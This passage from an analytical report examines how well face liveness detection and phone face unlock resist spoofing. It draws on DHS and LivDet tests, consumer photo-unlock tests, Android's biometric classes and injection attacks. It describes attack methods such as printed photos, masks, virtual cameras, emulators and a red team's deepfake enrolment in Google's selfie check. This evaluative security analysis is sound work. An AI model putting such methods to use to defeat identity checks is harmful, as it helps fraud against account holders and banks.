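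Only one company, Dermalog, entered a complete device. Its camera measures heat as well as colour and depth. The device detected all 23 prints and accepted all 33 genuine presentations, but it missed 5 of 37 rigid 3D masks, mainly because the testers had warmed those masks to body temperature. A fixed dataset of colour images can't include this kind of adaptation.

The 2026 competition used ten attack types, including a new 3D mask with a made-up skin tone. According to Incode (2026), an identity-checking company that took part, eleven teams entered 19 image algorithms, 11 video algorithms and one complete system. Incode won the video category with an average error of 4.74 per cent, compared with 8.94 per cent for the next team. The 2024 video winner had an average error of 4.13 per cent, but the attacks were different, so the higher figure in 2026 doesn't show that detection got worse.

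### Homeland Security's first round

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests liveness products for remote identity checks, in which people prove who they are by taking a selfie on a phone. It divides the products into active and passive groups by how they are tested. Volunteers use the active products live, on a phone running the company's own capture software, while the passive products receive images that the testers have already collected. These are not quite the usual meanings of the terms, since a user of an active product may only have to look at the camera.

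In 2024, DHS tested six active and 15 passive products in the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD). It wanted both the APCER and the BPCER below 3 per cent. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that 661 volunteers took part, and its *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports more than 1,200 attacks.

Two active and two passive products stopped every attack. One product that DHS considered representative of the state of the art missed 88 per cent of attacks with screens and printouts, the oldest and cheapest kind. The median product missed only 2 per cent of them.

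None of the active products met the 3 per cent limit for rejecting genuine users, and their rejection rates ranged from 3.5 to 58.6 per cent. The error rate was 9 per cent for people aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent for older people. Nine of the 15 passive products met the limit.

### The 2025 round

DHS ran a second round in 2025, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), with six active and twelve passive products. Paravision (2026), one of the companies that entered, describes three classes of attack. Class A covers cheap attacks such as printouts and screen replays, class B covers masks and cut-out photographs, and class C covers attacks that need special hardware or more money.

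The results, published in 2026, identify products only by aliases. Each company decides whether to reveal its own, and those that did badly have little reason to. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the twelve passive products met the DHS threshold for BPCER, but only one, Paravision's, met the threshold for APCER. Of the six active products, three met the APCER threshold and two met the BPCER threshold.

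One of those three active products came from Identy.io. Its announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), gives separate figures for the two phone systems. The table lists three of the strongest results.

| Product | Group | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 3.4% on Android, about 6% on iOS |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | 0.5% |
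| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |

The APCER figures are higher than an average would be because, as Incode, which also entered this test, explains, DHS reports only the worst subtype of attack within the worst class. A product with no errors on three subtypes and 13 per cent on a fourth would get a published figure of 13 per cent. That example is probably close to Incode's own result, since Incode came second among the passive products and Paravision puts the second-best rate at eight times its own, or about 14 per cent.

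Because DHS reports the worst case, nobody should compare the 1.7 per cent directly with an average from LivDet-Face.

Paravision concludes from its result that passive checks in general no longer have to be weaker than active ones. Its product supports this, but the other eleven passive products all missed the APCER threshold. Paravision also says its product is about ten times faster than the best active one, at 2.3 seconds against 23, but DHS timed only the software for passive products and the whole user interaction for active ones.

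More expensive attacks were not always harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* describes two products from Aware. The active one stopped all attacks in classes A and B. The passive one stopped all attacks in class C but failed the APCER threshold, so it must have missed cheaper attacks. A product that resists costly masks may therefore not resist a photograph.

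Idemia's results also show that a perfect score in one test doesn't guarantee another in the next. Its product stopped every attack in 2024, but in 2025 it missed 3.3 per cent of attacks in the subtype it handled worst. The attacks may have been harder or the settings looser, but the published figures don't show which.

### Dim rooms and different phones

In September 2024, Howard and colleagues, from the laboratory that runs the DHS tests, measured how well nine commercial passive products handled genuine users outside ideal conditions. They photographed 634 volunteers with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. In two conditions, a staff member guided the volunteer. In the third, an app took the picture automatically, as it would for someone using it at home.

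A product passed if it rejected fewer than 3 per cent of users on the phone where it performed worst. The last column gives the rejection rate that a statistical model predicts for a typical product.

| Condition | Products that passed | Predicted BPCER |
|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, guided by staff | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Office lighting, automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Dim lighting, guided by staff | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

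The companies had set all nine products to reject 1 per cent of genuine users. In office lighting, the actual rejection rates on each product's worst phone ranged from 0 to 44 per cent. One product rejected nobody in office lighting, but in dim lighting it rejected 66 per cent of the volunteers on the iPhone and 4 per cent on the Samsung.

The experiment included no attacks, but its results still matter for security. Most people who use an identity check are genuine, so operators will hear complaints about wrongful rejection long before they see evidence of fraud. Howard and colleagues expect some operators to respond by loosening the settings. The product would then miss more attacks, even in good light, and its earlier test score would no longer apply.

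### What a laboratory certificate means

Companies advertise certificates more often than DHS results. For a certificate, an accredited laboratory tests the product under Part 3 of the ISO/IEC standard. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* explains that the standard doesn't define levels of attack or a pass mark. Laboratories set their own, and the levels used by iBeta, a US laboratory, have become the usual reference.

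iBeta has three levels of increasing difficulty. Identy.io equates the first two with the DHS classes A and B, and Incode describes the third as simulating well-funded attackers with highly realistic masks. To pass, a product must stop every attack, but iBeta often allows it to reject up to 15 per cent of genuine users. The public list shows only which products have passed. A certified product may therefore turn away about one genuine user in seven without a customer being able to tell from the list.

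Paravision did well in the DHS test, RIVR, and has an interest in promoting it over certificates, but its own figures support its argument. Its product made no errors of either kind at iBeta's second level, then missed 1.7 per cent of attacks of the worst subtype in RIVR. Identy.io's product also made no errors at the first two levels, but it rejected several per cent of genuine users in RIVR. Incode passed the third level with no errors two or three months after RIVR, but it had changed its models in between, so that comparison is less informative.

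A perfect result leaves the same kind of uncertainty as the zero error rates on Replay-Attack. Suppose a laboratory makes 150 attacks and none succeeds. If the product's true miss rate is p and the attacks are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁵⁰

The highest rate compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.020

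The true rate could therefore be as high as about 2 per cent. The same formula gives the chance that a flawed product passes.

| True miss rate | Chance of stopping all 150 attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 47% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 2% | 5% |

A product that misses one attack in a hundred would pass about one time in five. If its maker could submit it twice without changes, the chance of at least one pass would rise to 39 per cent. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attacks without a success.

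Repeated attacks with the same mask provide less evidence than independent ones, because a product that detects a mask once will probably detect it again.

### One attack in a thousand sessions

The harm from each kind of error depends on how often people attack. A hypothetical identity service might handle a million sessions, of which one in 1,000 is an attack, using a product with an APCER of 2 per cent and a BPCER of 5 per cent. Several products in the DHS tests did worse.

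attacks that pass = 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 20

genuine users rejected = 1,000,000 × 0.999 × 0.05 = 49,950

The product stops 980 of the 1,000 attacks. But it rejects 50,930 sessions in all, so fewer than 2 per cent of its rejections are attacks. Staff reviewing the rejections would see about 52 cases for every real attack, which makes it tempting to approve people without checking carefully.

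Suppose the operator loosens the threshold, so that the BPCER falls to 1 per cent and the APCER rises to 10 per cent. The product now rejects 9,990 genuine users, about 40,000 fewer than before, and lets through 100 attacks, 80 more than before. The change is worthwhile only if one successful attack does less harm than about 500 wrongful rejections, and for a service that opens bank accounts, an attack may well do more.

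Allowing retries changes both how many genuine users are rejected and how many attackers get through. A genuine user in a dim room with an unsuitable phone will probably fail again for the same reason, so more people would fail twice in a row than the 0.25 per cent expected if errors were independent. An attacker with a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a nearly 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

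The 20 attacks would still have to match the target, which would stop many poor masks but few good photographs.

The calculation also assumes that attackers use the same mix of methods as the testers. NIST's best algorithm missed 13 per cent of type 4 attacks. If all the attackers switched to a method that the product missed that often, 130 attacks would pass instead of 20.

### Whether the tests include adversarial markings

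None of these tests is known to have included a live person wearing a marking computed to change the face matcher's result. The evidence that they did not is stronger for some tests than for others.

In its 2023 report, NIST disclosed three of its nine attack types: photographs, silicone masks and ordinary protective face masks. Some of the protective masks had patterns, but NIST used common masks and counted them only as evasion. NIST states that public sources describe all six undisclosed types. Researchers had published computed glasses in 2016, so one of the six could be an adversarial marking, but the published report doesn't confirm this or rule it out.

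**LivDet-Face** 2024 had nine types of attack, all listed by the organisers, and none is a computed marking. The closest is a face projected onto a white plastic mask, which resembles the projected-light attacks but has no live face underneath. Incode names only some of the ten types in the 2026 edition, and those are masks.

**Homeland Security.** The companies and Biometric Update mention printouts, screens, masks and cut-out photographs, but not computed markings. Class C could in principle include computed markings, because it is defined by cost and equipment.

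A certificate is no evidence that a product resists markings on a live face unless the laboratory reports testing them. The ISO/IEC definition covers such markings, but a laboratory can choose which attacks to use, and the companies mention only masks by name when they describe iBeta's levels.

The DHS programme tests matching separately from liveness. In the 2024 matching test, 63 per cent of the systems rejected random impostors more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Impostors from the target's demographic group succeeded ten times as often as random ones. The results of the two tests can't be combined into a success rate for computed glasses, because the matching test used ordinary selfies and the APCER from the liveness test doesn't show whether an attacker would have matched anyone.

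Adding markings to these tests would be harder than adding another kind of mask. A tester can show the same photograph to 18 products because a good picture of the target matches in nearly all of them. But glasses computed for one matcher may have no effect on another, as the transfer experiments showed, so most products could look robust against a stored image of someone wearing them without having been properly tested. The tester would have to compute new markings for each product's matcher and report the IAPAR as well as the APCER.

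## Phones and identity checks in everyday use

The government tests covered products for remote identity checks. For phones, the main public evidence comes from consumer groups, which enrol an owner on an ordinary handset and then hold a photograph of the owner up to the camera. This tests the matcher and liveness check together as one system.

### Consumer tests with a photograph

Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports the largest of these tests. Since October 2022, the British consumer group Which? has tested 208 phones and fooled 133 of them with a printed photograph. The failure rate was 53 per cent in 2023, 72 per cent in 2024 and 63 per cent in 2025.

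The Dutch group Consumentenbond published a similar result in July 2026. According to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026), a photograph opened 92 of the 133 phones still on sale that the group had tested since June 2023. By coincidence, 133 is also the number of phones fooled in the Which? tests.

| Test | Phones tested | Phones fooled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
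| Consumentenbond, 2019 | 110 | 42 | 38% |
| Which?, 2023 | 48 | 19 | 40% |
| Which?, 2026 | 208 | 133 | 64% |
| Consumentenbond, 2026 | 133 | 92 | 69% |

The attack took little skill. Which?'s announcement of its 2023 result, *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*, describes photos of modest resolution printed on plain paper with an office printer. Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo* reports that in 2019 Consumentenbond used the kind of photos found on social media or in security camera footage. WeLiveSecurity (2019) noted that the Dutch group gave few details of its method but did not need realistic masks or 3D-printed heads.

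The 2019 count is a little inflated. Android Authority's *Face unlock easily defeated with photo in over 30 smartphone models* (2019) points out that Consumentenbond counted regional and dual-SIM versions of the same phone separately.

All these figures are shares of phone models, which may differ a great deal from the share of people at risk, because a failing model may sell in the millions or hardly at all. Face unlock was also optional on every phone that failed in 2023, and some owners will never have turned it on.

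### Whether the two groups share their data

The two 2026 results add up to 225 failures among 341 phones, but that total almost certainly counts some models twice, because both groups report that the OnePlus 15 and phones from Samsung's Galaxy S25 range failed.

The overlap may go further, because Which? and Consumentenbond both belong to ICRT, an international consortium whose members share the cost of product tests and run more than 60 large joint programmes. For example, specialist laboratories in Europe test phones for the Australian group Choice, using a method that consumer organisations from around the world have agreed on, according to Choice's *How we test smartphones*. Consumentenbond also ran its 2019 test with international partners, according to Mayersen's *Photos unlock 40% of Android phones with face recognition*.

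Neither group said in its 2026 announcement whether its results came from a joint test. According to Darlow's *How we test mobile phones*, Which? buys its phones from shops, sends them to an independent laboratory and has a scientific adviser who instructs that laboratory. This is compatible with either separate or shared testing. Until one of the groups publishes its raw results, the two figures are best read as overlapping accounts of the same market, and their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

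The trend is also uncertain. Which? tests at least 65 phones a year, so the fall from 72 to 63 per cent amounts to about six phones. A few more budget handsets in one year's selection could produce a change of that size. The group also changed its test procedures slightly in 2024, the year with the highest failure rate, although Darlow says most of the tests stayed the same. Consumentenbond's figure rose by more, from 43 to 69 per cent in three years, but its mix of brands may also have changed. The figures do rule out a steady improvement since 2019.

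### Cameras and software

Most Android phones recognise faces with the ordinary front camera, which records a flat picture. Speight blames the failures on the lack of depth, and the results partly support this. All nine iPhones passed in 2019 (The Register, 2019), and Apple's phones, which measure depth, still pass. Honor told Which? that its "Pro" models also have 3D recognition.

But Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 pass the photo test with an ordinary camera and no depth sensor. The Pixel 8 has a single front camera much like the Pixel 7's, but Google allowed face unlock on the Pixel 7 only to open the phone, not to approve payments. Android Central's *Why the Pixel 8's Face Unlock upgrade is a big deal* attributes the difference to software, which Google describes only as new machine learning. Google's *Meet Pixel 8 and Pixel 8 Pro, our newest phones* states that the newer system meets Android's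 highest security class. Google both makes the phone and writes the Android rules, so the passes in the two consumer groups' independent tests are better evidence.

A phone's price is a poor guide to whether a photo can fool its face recognition. Most of the phones that failed in 2023 were cheap or mid-range, starting at £89.99, but a Motorola that launched at £949.99 failed too. Phones that failed in Dutch testing in 2026 include a Samsung at €1,250 and an Oppo at €1,300. Samsung's results vary even among its best phones. Some of them passed in 2019, the Galaxy S25 range failed, and the S26 range passed.

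A phone that rejects photographs may still unlock for the wrong person. Android Authority mentions a Pixel 8 Pro that unlocked for its owner's sibling. This is a single report of a matching error, which no liveness check can prevent.

### The cost of rejecting the owner

A stricter liveness check also refuses the owner more often. Someone who unlocks a phone 50 times a day would be refused five times at a false rejection rate of 10 per cent and once at 2 per cent. Owners notice these refusals, but most will never find out that a photograph would have unlocked their phone under a looser check.

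The need for speed also limits which checks a phone can use. The Android Open Source Project, which publishes the rules a phone must meet to count as Android-compatible, strongly recommends that face unlock reject the owner less than 10 per cent of the time and open the screen within a second. Pulse checks and random challenges take several seconds, so the remaining options are a quick passive check or extra hardware.

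Phone makers don't publish their thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how many phones fail because of a lenient setting and how many fail because their software can't distinguish skin from paper. In the 2019 test, some phones from Huawei, LG, Lenovo and Samsung resisted the photograph, depending on the model and the settings. At least part of the weakness on those phones therefore came from the settings chosen.

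### Android's three classes

Android's rules allow a phone to have weak face unlock if the phone restricts what face unlock can do. The rules sort biometrics into three classes, mainly by spoof acceptance rate, which is Android's name for the IAPAR measured with copies of the owner's biometric traits. They set separate limits for simpler attacks (Level A) and more elaborate ones (Level B).

| Class | Limit for all attacks | Level A limit | Level B limit | What the face can do |
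|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 7% | 20% | Unlock the phone, confirm actions in apps, release an app's secret keys |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 30% | Unlock the phone, confirm actions in apps |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | Unlock the phone |

No single type of attack may succeed more than 40 per cent of the time in any class. A phone using a Class 1 or 2 biometric must also ask for a PIN, pattern or password at least once a day, and must ask for a method stronger than the biometric after four hours without use or three failed attempts. The rules strongly recommend a liveness check for Class 2 but don't explicitly require one.

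If attempts are independent, a limit of 30 per cent per attempt means a thief's chance of succeeding at least once in three tries can be as high as 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. At the Class 2 limit of 20 per cent it is 49 per cent, and at 7 per cent it is 20 per cent. The three-failure rule doesn't apply to Class 3, so a patient attacker may get more tries there.

Android limits the rate at which photographs may unlock a phone, but the consumer groups publish only a pass or a fail, so it is hard to tell whether the phones that failed broke Android's rules. A phone that opened for three photographs in ten would look like a clear failure to a tester but still fall within Class 1, while one that opened for nine in ten would exceed the limit. Which? wrote in 2023 that photographs worked "easily and repeatedly". This suggests a high rate, but nobody can check it against the limit without the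 number of attempts.

Which? also compared its results with a voluntary European standard under which, by its account, flat face recognition should be fooled no more than once in 50,000 attempts. That comparison probably mixes two kinds of error. Android uses the same figure to limit its false acceptance rate, which is how often a phone accepts a randomly chosen stranger, and sets a separate, much looser limit for photographs. If the European figure is also a false acceptance rate, it sets no limit on photo attacks.

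### How Android measures the rate

The Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* describes a test that answers one criticism of the laboratory datasets, which is that their makers recorded each attack without knowing how a detector would respond. Testers first look for the conditions in which a copy of a face works best on the phone being tested. They then count successes over at least ten enrolled people, with at least ten attempts on each.

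The copy also has to be good enough for the face matcher to accept it when the liveness check is switched off. Otherwise the matcher could reject a blurred print, and the tester would wrongly credit the liveness check.

Even a hundred attempts give only a rough estimate. The project recommends a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so a phone that scores exactly 7 per cent might have a true rate anywhere from 2 to 12 per cent, a range that crosses the Class 3 boundary.

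Google chose the 7 per cent limit because most fingerprint sensors achieved about that rate at the time, and it left room to lower the limit as the technology improved (Android Developers Blog, 2018). The limit is still 7 per cent in the current rules. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports that some critics think a system should let through closer to 1 per cent of attacks to be called strong. At 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds would be about 3 per cent, instead of about 20 per cent.

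Makers have had to measure the spoof acceptance rate of Class 1 systems only since Android 13, and the project notes that the class may disappear. If it did, makers of the phones that now fail would have to improve their face unlock or drop it. Consumentenbond's director, Sandra Molenaar, already wants this, saying phones should "either have good facial recognition or not have it at all".

### What the makers say

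Google told Which? in 2023 that manufacturers alone choose the class of their biometrics and are responsible for meeting the requirements. The manufacturers mostly replied that they offer face unlock as a convenience and that owners who want security should use something else.

Fairphone placed its system in Class 1 and noted that Android therefore blocks it from financial apps. Honor agreed that photographs, videos or silicone masks can trick 2D face recognition. Motorola recommends a PIN, password or pattern, and said its phones require one after a restart or four hours without use. HMD, which makes Nokia phones, confirmed in 2023 that its affected models were in Class 1, but said its own tests with printed pictures had found no problem. The two laboratories may have used different prints or lighting, but neither published enough detail to confirm this.

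Much of the dispute is about warnings. Android requires one when a Class 1 system's spoof acceptance rate is above 7 per cent. Which? goes further and asks for a prominent notice during set-up that mentions both photographs and lookalikes. By that standard, Xiaomi warned buyers adequately on 26 vulnerable models, while Motorola and OnePlus together sold 27 without an adequate warning. OnePlus disagrees, because it makes every user read a statement that an object or person resembling the owner might, in rare cases, open the phone. But "in rare cases" seems to understate the risk if a printed photo works in a routine laboratory test.

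A warning helps an owner who reads it and has an alternative to face recognition. It doesn't change the phone itself, so a phone model can satisfy Which? on this point and still be as easy to unlock as before.

### What an unlocked phone gives a thief

Android's class system limits the damage mainly in financial apps. For *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo*, Axworthy asked British banks in 2023 how they deal with weak face unlock. Twelve, including HSBC, Lloyds and Halifax, accepted face recognition only on iPhones. On Android, the Co-operative Bank required Class 3, Nationwide required Class 2 or 3, and NatWest ran its own liveness check. Google Wallet also requires Class 3 for larger payments, though at the time British users could pay up to £45 without unlocking the phone.

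Messages, photographs and email usually have no second identity check once the phone is unlocked. Email is the most serious of these, because a thief who controls the inbox can reset passwords for other services. However, the thief must have the phone in hand, so the attack cannot be carried out remotely or on thousands of phones at once.

How robust a phone's face recognition needs to be depends on what it unlocks. If a face opens only the lock screen and the banking app requires a fingerprint, a successful photo attack exposes private data but not the bank account. Any attack, including one that uses a marking on a live face, can do more harm on a phone whose face unlock approves payments. Such phones are also the least likely to accept a photograph.

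### Public demonstrations and recorded cases

Public demonstrations of attacks on face unlock are nearly as old as the feature itself. Sébastien Marcel of the Idiap Research Institute described several in a 2025 lecture, *Face Presentation Attack Detection*. In 2011, a photograph unlocked a Galaxy Nexus running Android 4.0. In 2017, a specially made mask unlocked an iPhone X, despite claims that Face ID could resist masks.

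Marcel's list also includes cases from outside security research. In 2019, primary school children in China found that they could open face-recognition lockers with a photograph of the owner's face. This photo attack required no training and no equipment beyond the picture.

In two other cases, silicone masks fooled people. Conrad Zdzierak wore one during bank robberies in the United States and passed as a man of another race. A young man boarded a flight in Hong Kong disguised as an elderly one, took the mask off during the journey and asked for refugee status in Canada. Gilmer and colleagues predicted that an attacker facing a human guard would prefer such a disguise to glasses with a computed pattern, and the passenger's choice fits that prediction. Neither case is much evidence of how face recognition software would have responded.

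A November 2024 alert on deepfake fraud from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, gives some indication of what banks face in online identity checks. Haider, who works for a company that sells identity checks, summarises the parts of the alert that concern face verification in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* FinCEN tells banks to treat a customer's use of a third-party webcam plugin during a live check as a red flag, along with location or device data that don't fit the identity documents. It also asks banks to put a common label on their reports of suspected deepfakes, so that it can group them.

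A webcam plugin can replace the camera's video, so this red flag suggests injection rather than a photograph held in front of the lens. The alert is a warning about methods, not a record of convictions. A suspicious activity report records what a bank suspected, and FinCEN notes that one red flag doesn't prove wrongdoing.

### Injection in identity checks

Someone opening an account from home controls the phone or computer that runs the check. Haider lists four ways an attacker can exploit this: install a virtual camera, run the app on an emulator (a program that imitates a phone), alter the app's code on a phone whose protections they have removed, or send doctored images straight to the provider's servers. In all four, there is no paper or screen for a texture check to detect.

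*Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, 2026) reported in August that researchers at the news site Cybernews had found an Android toolkit that passes off fake photos and videos as a live camera feed. The discovery shows that someone saw a use for such a tool, but not how often criminals succeed with it, which depends on each service's defences.

These defences differ from those against photographs, and they don't make the matcher or the liveness check any better at judging faces. An app installed on a phone can usually inspect the device more closely than a web page can, so Haider suggests paying particular attention to checks that run in a browser. A bank can also put low limits on new accounts and repeat the check before the first large transfer, which reduces how much an attacker can gain with a fake face.

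Testing has lagged behind injection attacks, and a European specification for it, CEN/TS 18099, appeared only in late 2024. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, addresses injection in its requirements for face verification but doesn't require independent laboratories to test products against it.

### The test of Google's selfie check

In late July 2026, Google began letting users log in to or recover an account with a selfie video. Google said the feature had active liveness detection and deepfake protection. Biometric Update's *Reality Defender red team enrolls fake faces in Google’s biometric account protection* describes how an employee of Reality Defender tried to get past it. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it benefits if liveness checks look inadequate.

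The employee used a company-owned account and tried to enrol two synthetic faces, using commercially available software to swap faces and manipulate the camera feed. Both attempts succeeded. The team built no special model and didn't break into Google's systems. They used a Windows 11 laptop with an Nvidia graphics card and the Edge browser, and the researcher cautions that other set-ups might give different results.

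The attack worked in both attempts, so it can succeed, but two attempts are too few to show that it usually does. The result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 16 per cent.

The test also did not involve the matcher, because a new enrolment has no earlier reference to match. To take over someone else's account, an attacker would need a swap that resembled the face already on file, and would need to get past Google's other checks on suspicious logins. The employee did not steal an account or a password. The result is direct but tiny evidence about liveness, and it covers only one of the several steps in account theft.

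### Markings outside the laboratory

The real cases in Marcel's lecture involve photographs and masks, not computed markings. However, the lecture gives only a handful of examples to introduce a technical subject, so it is weak evidence of how often anyone has used a computed marking.

Android's official test leaves markings out as well. It mainly measures resistance to copies of the owner's face and does not cover attacks with LEDs or patterns. The project says this is because nobody has yet shown that such attacks work against face recognition with depth sensing, but it considers this plausible and promises to revise the test if it happens. Yang and colleagues' 3D-printed patches, which passed both checks on devices with depth cameras, nearly meet that condition. Android could class them as partial copies of the target, but its current list of attacks has no category for them. A phone can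 therefore hold Android's highest class without having been tested against markings.

Part of the argument for general robustness was that some attackers would turn to markings once liveness checks stopped photographs. On most of the Android models in the consumer tests, attackers don't need markings yet because a photograph still works. For remote identity checks, the toolkit and FinCEN's red flags suggest that attackers who can't use a photograph can use injection instead. The prediction is more plausible for a stolen iPhone or an unattended border gate, where both methods are hard to use, but an outsider would have trouble finding out if it came true.

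### Why a lack of recorded cases proves little

Axworthy observes that if someone unlocks a phone with a photograph, the owner is unlikely to find out. The phone unlocks as it does dozens of times a day. If the owner later discovers that someone has read their messages, they may suspect a guessed PIN. If the phone was stolen, the police report may omit how the thief unlocked it, because nobody knows.

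Each of these steps removes cases from the record. Suppose that thieves open 10,000 phones with photographs in a year. If one owner in 20 notices, one in ten of those goes to the police, and one police report in 50 identifies the method, the expected number of recorded cases is

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 1

If cases enter the record independently, the chance of finding none is about 37 per cent. With 100 successful markings a year and the same rates, the expected number of recorded cases is 0.01, and the record would be empty 99 per cent of the time. The record would also be empty if nobody had ever used a marking. These rates are invented, but any similar chain of small fractions has the same effect.

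Markings may be even harder to trace than photographs. The system can log an attack when a liveness check stops a photograph. But a successful marking looks like an ordinary login, and one that doesn't raise the match score enough looks like a live person who doesn't match, as when a friend picks up the phone by mistake.

The lack of known cases would be stronger evidence if someone had searched where cases could be found. A phone owner can rarely recover the picture that opened the phone, but an identity-checking service may keep its selfies and could examine a random sample of the ones it accepted. If reviewers found no marked faces in 3,000 accepted sessions, the true share would probably be below 0.1 per cent, assuming they could recognise a marking. If they missed about half of the marked faces, as people did with Sharif and colleagues' computed eyeglass patterns, they could rule out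 only a share above 0.2 per cent. At a service with a million accepted sessions, as many as 2,000 could then still involve marked faces.
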